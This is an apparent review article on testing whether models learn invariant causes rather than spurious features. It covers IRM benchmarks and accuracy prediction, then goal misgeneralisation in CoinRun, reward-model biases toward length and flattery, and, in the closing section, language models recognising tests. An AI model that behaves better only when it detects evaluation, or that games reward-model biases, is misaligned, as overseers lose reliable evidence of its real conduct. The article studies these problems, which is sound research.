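A more direct check is to generate data from known equations and compare what a model has learned with those equations. In their first experiment, Arjovsky and colleagues extended their example with $X_1$ and $X_2$ to ten variables that cause the answer and ten that the answer causes. They trained linear models on three environments and recorded two numbers for each:

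- the average squared error in the weights on the causal variables
- the overall size of the weights on the non-causal variables, which should be zero

The original example shows why both numbers are needed. If we pool its two training environments, ERM puts a weight of 0.06 on $X_1$ and 0.94 on $X_2$:

| Predictor | Squared error in the causal weight | Size of the non-causal weight |
|---|---|---|
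| ERM | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| All weights zero | 1 | 0 |
| Causal rule | 0 | 0 |

A model that ignores every variable would be perfect if judged only by the second number, the error on the non-causal weights. Invariant causal prediction came close to this, since it left out most variables and had small errors on the non-causal weights but large ones on the causal weights.

Arjovsky and colleagues repeated the comparison in eight versions of the problem, which varied in where the noise entered and whether a hidden variable influenced both the inputs and the answer. In half of them, the model received only scrambled mixtures of the variables, so the researchers had to unscramble its weights before the comparison. IRM had the most accurate weights in all eight versions, and in most cases its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's.

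This check works because each weight in a linear model corresponds to a known variable. A network trained on photographs has no known true weights to compare with its own, so researchers have to test how its predictions change instead.

### Linear unit tests

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into six small problems: three basic ones, and the same three with the inputs scrambled. Each has five invariant and five spurious features, and by default three training environments with 10,000 examples each. In the test data, the spurious features are shuffled among the examples, so a model can reach the lowest possible error only by ignoring them. An "oracle", which is ERM trained on data shuffled in the same way, shows how low that error is.

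Example 1 is a regression problem like the one with $X_1$ and $X_2$. In environment $e$, the five invariant features $x_{\mathrm{inv}}$ have mean 0 and variance $\sigma_e^2$, and the rest follows from

$$\tilde y\sim\mathcal N(W_{yx}x_{\mathrm{inv}},\sigma_e^2),\qquad x_{\mathrm{spu}}\sim\mathcal N(W_{xy}\tilde y,1),\qquad y=\tfrac15\sum_{k=1}^{5}\tilde y_k .$$

The matrices $W_{yx}$ and $W_{xy}$ are random but the same in every environment. The values of $\sigma_e^2$ are 0.1, 1.5 and 2, so the spurious features are a better guide to $y$ in some environments than in others. The mean squared errors were:

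| Method | First environment | Second environment | Third environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.62 | 14.25 | 24.22 |
| IRMv1 | 0.20 | 11.98 | 21.27 |
| Oracle | 0.05 | 11.27 | 19.93 |

IRMv1 was much closer to the oracle than ERM was. The oracle's errors are far larger than the equations imply. They match a sum of five noise terms with *standard deviations* of 0.1, 1.5 and 2, so the experiments probably used a slightly different formula from the one printed. This doesn't affect the comparison between methods.

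Researchers disagree about whether Example 1 is a fair test. In *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020), Koyama and Yamaguchi tested their method on the other problems but left this one out. Like $X_1$, the features that Example 1 treats as invariant fail the paper's stricter definition of invariance, because the noise in $y$ changes between environments.

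Example 2 imitates the task of telling cows from camels. The animal stands on its usual background in 95%, 97% and 99% of the examples in the three environments, and the share of cows is 30%, 50% and 70%. Five features describe the animal and five the background. Before noise is added, each animal feature is $+0.01$ for a cow and $-0.01$ for a camel, and each background feature is $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand. The label depends only on the animal features, so a model that used them correctly would make no errors. But it would need very large weights on them, because they are a hundred times smaller than the background features.

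We can calculate how often a pure background rule would be wrong after the shuffling. In the first environment, 30% of the animals are cows and 32% of the backgrounds are grass, so the rule is wrong on $0.30\times0.68+0.70\times0.32=43\%$ of the examples. The same calculation for the other environments gives:

| Method | 30% cows | 50% cows | 70% cows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 40% | 47% | 40% |
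| IRMv1 | 43% | 50% | 42% |
| Background rule (calculated) | 43% | 50% | 42% |
| Oracle | 0% | 0% | 0% |

IRMv1's errors are the same as the background rule's, so it probably learned to use only the background. IRM's objective may not be at fault, since the animal rule is invariant and has the lowest possible training error. Aubin and colleagues point out that gradient descent, which changes weights in small steps, has difficulty reaching the large weights this rule requires. The test shows that training failed, but not whether the objective or the optimisation was responsible.

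With three environments, no method came close to the oracle on any problem except Example 1. *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation* (Xiao and Madhyastha, 2021) also found that IRMv1 can generalise worse than ERM, and recommended more rigorous tests of this kind.

Later methods did better. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) reports that its method matched the oracle on both versions of Example 2 with only a few environments. In Example 3, the spurious features separate the classes more widely than the invariant ones, but in a different direction in each environment. The method matched the oracle there once the environments outnumbered the five spurious features. The unit tests can be solved, but success on ten-dimensional linear problems is weak evidence that a method will work on photographs.

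Aubin and colleagues designed the problems to compare training methods, but we could also use them to check measures of invariance. We would write down linear predictors with known weights on the spurious features, calculate a proposed measure for each, and see whether it ranks them correctly.

### Measures that predict accuracy

The largest comparisons ask a different question, which is whether a measure can predict a model's accuracy in a new environment. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, trained about 12,000 networks with ERM on Rotated MNIST, VLCS and PACS. They started with a well-known theoretical limit:

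$$\epsilon_T\le\epsilon_S+d+\lambda .$$

Here $\epsilon_T$ is the error in the new environment and $\epsilon_S$ is the error on fresh data from the training environments. The distance $d$ measures how easily a classifier can use the network's features to tell the two sets of data apart, and $\lambda$ is the lowest total error that one classifier could have on both. Calculating $\lambda$ requires labels from the new environment. Without $\lambda$, the theory predicted the actual error poorly, with rank correlations of at most about 0.15.

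The best single predictor was the entropy of the network's predictions in the new environment, which is high when the predicted probabilities are spread evenly across classes. Its rank correlation with the error was 0.734, compared with 0.712 for $\epsilon_S$. Entropy did better than $\epsilon_S$ on Rotated MNIST (0.853 to 0.744) but worse on VLCS and PACS, so its small overall lead depends on the choice of datasets.

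Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten methods that predict accuracy from unlabelled data, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Four did relatively well overall:

- ATC finds a confidence threshold on ordinary labelled data, then predicts that accuracy will equal the share of new examples above it.
- Neighbourhood invariance measures how consistently a model labels altered copies of the same example.
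- Agreement uses how often different models give the same answer.
- COTT compares the labels a model predicts on the new data with the true labels on ordinary data.

These are some of their rank correlations with actual accuracy:

| Shifted data | ATC | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Other artistic styles (PACS) | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
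| Waterbirds on land | 0.22 | −0.19 | 0.47 | −0.88 |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.83 |
| Women who are ill (chest X-rays, CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

The last three rows are groups for which a strong correlation in the training data is misleading. On these groups, the methods often fail or rank the models in reverse. Yu, Li and colleagues suggest that the models are confidently wrong, for example when they classify blond men as not blond. COTT has a further problem because everyone in such a group has the same true label, so even a perfect model's predictions would differ greatly from the ordinary mix of labels. But the shared label can't fully explain the failures, because when Yu, Li and colleagues tested five other methods, including neighbourhood invariance and agreement, on single classes of PACS without a strong spurious correlation, their average rank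 correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79.

They prefer rank correlation to $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight line through the scores explains. For $n$ models, if $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s rank by score and its rank by accuracy, the rank correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

Three of their cases show why rank correlation is better than $R^2$ for choosing between models. In one, $R^2$ was 0.91 but $\rho$ was only 0.48, because a few very inaccurate models produced most of the apparent fit. In another, the better models tended to get lower scores, so $\rho$ was −0.91, but $R^2$ was still 0.88 because it doesn't depend on the direction of the relationship. In the third, accuracy rose with the score along a curve, so $R^2$ was 0.48 but $\rho$ was 0.79. Using rank correlation doesn't, however, make accuracy a better standard for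 invariance.

Predicting accuracy is useful when a new environment has no labels, but a model's outputs on unlabelled data can't reveal every failure. On Colored MNIST with balanced labels, half the images are red however often colour matches the label. A model that uses only colour therefore gives the same mix of predictions, with the same confidence and entropy, in an environment where it is 85% accurate and in one where it is 10% accurate. Two such models also agree on every image in both environments. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) makes a similar criticism of methods that use only the evaluated model's outputs, and adds evidence from a second, more robust model. That can help if the second model doesn't rely on the same spurious feature.

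*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats predicting performance and characterising properties such as invariance as separate kinds of evaluation. The distinction matters for neighbourhood invariance, which predicts accuracy badly on the chest X-rays (a correlation of −0.79) but may still correctly measure how little the models react to altered copies of an image.

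### Requirements for a measure

There is no agreed standard for measures of invariance, but we can infer four requirements from this evidence.

First, a measure should distinguish models that have the same accuracy but rely on different features. The digit and colour rules are a good test case in the environment where both are 75% accurate, because recolouring the images separates them completely.

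A measure should also not give a good score to a model that ignores its input. The IRMv1 penalty and the gap between environments both fail this requirement, since each can be zero for a constant prediction. Adding a second measure of whether the model uses the invariant feature, such as the error in the causal weights, can solve this problem.

The third requirement is that a measure give the right answer in synthetic cases where that answer is known. These cases should vary, because each can expose a different mistake. In Example 2, the background features are a hundred times larger than the animal features, so a model with a weight of 10 on every animal feature and 1 on every background feature is affected ten times as much by the background. Comparing the weights alone would wrongly suggest that the model relies mostly on the animal. Failure in such cases is a good reason to reject a measure,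 although one that passes may still not work on photographs.

Finally, a model trained directly on a measure should not easily score well without learning invariant features. Vedantam and colleagues cite earlier findings that training a network to reduce the distance $d$ can increase $\lambda$, so the distance improves while the features get worse. Researchers could train models to improve a proposed measure and then check whether it still agrees with the models' known reliance on each feature. Any measure might fail under enough optimization, so it is safer to keep at least one out of training. Choosing the best of many models by that measure also optimizes for it somewhat, though probably less than training does.

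## What does this mean for language models and learned goals?

A system can behave well in every test without having learned the intended goal, if what it learned leads to the same behavior in those tests. A classifier with this problem may give wrong labels, but a system that acts could competently pursue the wrong goal, which is why safety researchers care about the problem.

### The coin at the end of the level

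The best-known demonstration uses the video game CoinRun, introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In each level, a character starts at the far left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on this game with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that its actions earn more reward. Then they moved the coin to a random reachable spot. The agents still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

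Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its abilities in the new environment but behaves as if it had a different goal, whereas in a capability failure it dies or gets stuck.

The game always puts the coin at the far right, so an agent that heads for the coin and one that heads right would earn the same reward, both in the original levels and in new ones. The designers had chosen the correct reward, since it was for exactly what they wanted.

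Without a baseline, even the score with moved coins might look like partial success. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) found that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava, not to seek out the coin.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether their agent had learned to move right or to find the wall beside the coin. When they made the end wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. Training had also produced a *critic*, a part of the system that estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic had therefore learned to value the wall instead of the coin, while the part that chose actions had learned to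 move right.

More varied training helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it much more often. If an agent that always runs right hits 55% of randomly placed coins, those levels lower its training score by only 0.9 percentage points. That gap would be easy to overlook in a table of results, but training can still use it because the coin predicts the reward perfectly. In Colored MNIST, ordinary training doesn't favour the digit over colour, because the noisy labels make the digit a less accurate predictor.

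How much variety training needs depends on the task. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), training with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in a maze, the agents kept relying on its usual location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area.

### Capability and alignment

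Krueger (2021), in *AI Alignment and Generalization in Deep Learning*, argues that high benchmark scores are often a good sign of what an AI system can do, but not of its *alignment*, or whether it does what its user wants, because systems often reach high scores in unexpected ways. Any solution that scores well may be acceptable if we care only about capability, but users usually have preferences that the score doesn't capture. An agent's high score on the original CoinRun levels is good evidence that it can run and jump, but no evidence that it is trying to reach the coin.

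Krueger adds that generalising well can differ from generalising like a human. For example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training made that choice wrong, so whether it was a mistake depends only on what the designers intended.

A benchmark can sometimes measure alignment. CoinRun with moved coins does so for one goal, but only because the researchers already suspected which other goal the agent might have learned.

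### Would a larger model be less confused?

Language models first learn to predict text from a fixed collection, and people then use them to give advice and take actions. Some safety researchers worry that this change will expose *causal confusion*, in which a model treats something that merely accompanies a result as its cause. For example, if someone wears shorts and buys ice cream on sunny days, but the training data don't include the weather, shorts help to predict ice cream purchases.

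Suppose people in shorts buy ice cream 90% of the time when it is sunny and 20% of the time when it isn't. In a town where 80% of the people in shorts are out in the sun, 76% of them buy ice cream. In a town where only 30% are in the sun, 41% buy it. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both towns, without town labels, predicts 58.5%, which is wrong in both towns, and more data from the same mixture would not correct the error.

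Acting on the correlation between shorts and ice cream sales is worse than predicting from it. A model asked how to sell more ice cream might suggest handing out shorts. It has learned $P(\text{ice cream}\mid\text{shorts})$, but the decision depends on $P(\text{ice cream}\mid do(\text{shorts}))$, where $do$ means that someone caused people to wear shorts. Following the advice would also put many people in shorts on cloudy days, which was rare in the data. A model that made this mistake about its own goal could behave like the CoinRun agents.

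Language models train on very diverse data, including text about many towns. This helps if the text contains clues, such as place names or remarks about the heat, that can take the place of environment labels. But the data may not contain every clue a model needs, and its diversity doesn't prevent a model from learning a new shortcut during later, narrower training, as the reward models below show.

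Another objection is that models can adapt to a new environment using information in their prompt. If a prompt describes 20 people in shorts, 15 of whom bought ice cream, this is over 100 times as likely in the first town as in the second. Models of 2026 are very good at adapting. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a system learns to act in unfamiliar abstract environments. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it with special software from OpenAI and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software. This is strong evidence against the idea that language models become incompetent whenever they have to act somewhere new.

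Out-of-distribution accuracy is weaker evidence about goals, because the benchmark defines what counts as success. A model also can't learn that handing out shorts is useless by adapting to a town's 76% rate. It would need to try handing them out or know why people buy ice cream.

A language model may well have learned about causes from text, since people have written a great deal about them, and humans also learn most of their science by reading. A current model can easily explain the ice cream example. It is harder to tell whether such knowledge affects what the model does when nobody asks about causes.

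The researchers who raised the worry are least certain about fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. Retraining the last layer of an image network on balanced data often corrected its reliance on a spurious feature, but someone had to know what to balance. Many leading models now also learn from the results of their own actions through reinforcement learning, so it is out of date to assume that they learn only from fixed data. However, the CoinRun agents also learned this way.

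### Reward models and length

Fine-tuning often relies on a *reward model*, which learns from human choices to score responses. Developers then train a language model to produce responses with high scores. In the standard method, the probability that a person prefers response $y^+$ to $y^-$ for a prompt $x$ is

$$\sigma\bigl(R(x,y^+)-R(x,y^-)\bigr),$$

where $R$ is the score and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. If people chose the longer response in most training pairs, the reward model can reduce its error by rewarding length, and the language model may then learn to pad its answers.

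*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies Veitch and colleagues' counterfactual invariance to this problem, which here means that changing only a response's length shouldn't change its score. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer responses sometimes contain more information, so part of the correlation between length and reward is legitimate. A good reward model should therefore ignore padding but still take the added information into account.

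Plotting reward against length can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) uses such a plot for mathematical answers and finds that its own model's average reward hardly varies with length (a standard deviation of 0.03). But if the longer answers were worse, a preference for length could offset their lower quality and leave the curve flat.

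Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, instead have a language model rewrite each response to change one attribute. Rewriting tends to change other things too, such as typos, so they rewrite the response a second time to restore the attribute, and compare the two rewrites. For a response $y$ that has the attribute, the estimated effect is

$$R\bigl(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\bigr)-R\bigl(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\bigr),$$

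where $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ is a rewrite without the attribute and $\mathrm{Re}(\cdot,1)$ is one with it.

A test of the method used film reviews, with typos added only to those that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. A rewrite that began with a consonant scored −5.6, because the rewriter had also fixed the typos. Comparing these two scores suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. A second rewrite, which began with a vowel again, also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct estimate of zero.

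The method assumes that the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and that their effect on the score doesn't depend on the attribute. On real reward models, it gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than simply comparing long and short responses did. Some of the reported "length bias" may therefore come from how people measured it.

### Changing only the style

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to test four reward models and three language models acting as judges. The researchers made 100 pairs of responses for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which response was better.

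How often a reward model prefers a feature isn't enough to show that the preference is wrong. The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People liked the lists too, and the models' choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of the list pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. The average rate of disagreement across all five features was 39.4%.

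Even a slight imbalance in the training data may encourage such preferences. When only one of two training responses contained jargon, people had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on examples in which a response with the unwanted feature was rejected. Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, but it rose for flattery, from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the correction went too far.

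A second test resembles reversing the colours in Colored MNIST. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) noticed that in the maths problems of a popular benchmark for reward models, the correct solution always put its final answer in a box, while the wrong one put it under an "Answer" heading. When they swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. A model relying only on the format would have scored near zero after the swap, so this one must have used something else too. But its original score overstated how well it could judge the mathematics.

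Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, measure reliance on style during training. They change surface features of the preferred response and calculate

$$s=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}|m-m_k|+\mu\,\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb 1[m_k<0].$$

Here $m$ is the original difference in score between the preferred and rejected responses, $m_k$ is the difference after the $k$-th edit, and $\mu$ weights the second term. That term counts edits after which the rejected response scores higher, including cases where it already scored higher before any edit. A high $s$ can therefore reflect an ordinary mistake as well as reliance on style.

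Their method gives less weight to training examples with a high $s$. The results on RM-Bench, which tests reward models at three levels of difficulty, were:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% |

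On the hard comparisons, where style is a poor guide to quality, the smaller model did worse than random guessing after ordinary training. DynaCF raised its accuracy by 8.7 points, but only to chance. The easy comparisons would have shown almost no difference between the two methods.

Newer reward models seem less prone to one of these faults, the tendency to agree with the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether a user's suggestion changes which answer a reward model prefers, using only questions that the model judged correctly without a suggestion. All five models showed some of this tendency, but the four newer ones did much better than the older one.

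### Missing labels and unknown training data

Nobody has a complete list of features to change when testing a general-purpose language model, and its training text is rarely labeled with the environments that matter. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in medicine. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the important groups of patients changed with new variants, vaccination and treatments, so a model trained to do well on the early groups could fail on later ones.

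They also prove a limit on group DRO, which minimises the worst error over known groups. Any population with at least two groups has at least one whose omission causes one of two problems. Either ordinary training already achieves the lowest possible worst-group error on the remaining groups, or some solution that achieves it is worse than ordinary training for the omitted group. Their own method needs no group labels, but it needs correct answers, which are hard to define for many open-ended requests.

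Langosco and colleagues also had the advantage of knowing that no ordinary training level had a coin in the middle. It is rarely so clear what is new to a language model, which is also a problem for the compositional tests. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) found no standard definition or unified measure of robustness, which makes results from different studies hard to compare.

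### When a model recognises the test

A language model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In its November 2026 system card, a safety report published with a new model, OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The two models performed similarly on most alignment tests.

The link between this finding and invariance is our inference, not OpenAI's. Whether a situation looks like a test is a feature of the input, and it shouldn't affect whether a model behaves well. If every test looks like a test, this feature never varies, so comparing results across tests can't reveal that a model relies on it. The coin's position in the original CoinRun levels poses the same problem.

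Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.2%. If a later version recognises 99%, the measured rate falls to 0.02%, even though it behaves no better in real use. Similar scores from two models are therefore hard to compare if one recognises tests more often.

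Researchers can try to make tests more realistic, or change the model's internal state so that it no longer treats a situation as a test. Anthropic tried the second approach in 2025, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. In one set of tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said it was being tested, or refused to answer, in about 13% of cases. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

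Even then, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test may make the model focus more on its ethical principles, without any intent to deceive. Test results would still be a poor guide to how the model behaves in situations it takes to be real. The experiment is the closest of these to changing only the unwanted feature, but suppressing internal features can have side effects, so the experiment can't give an exact rate of misbehaviour in real use.
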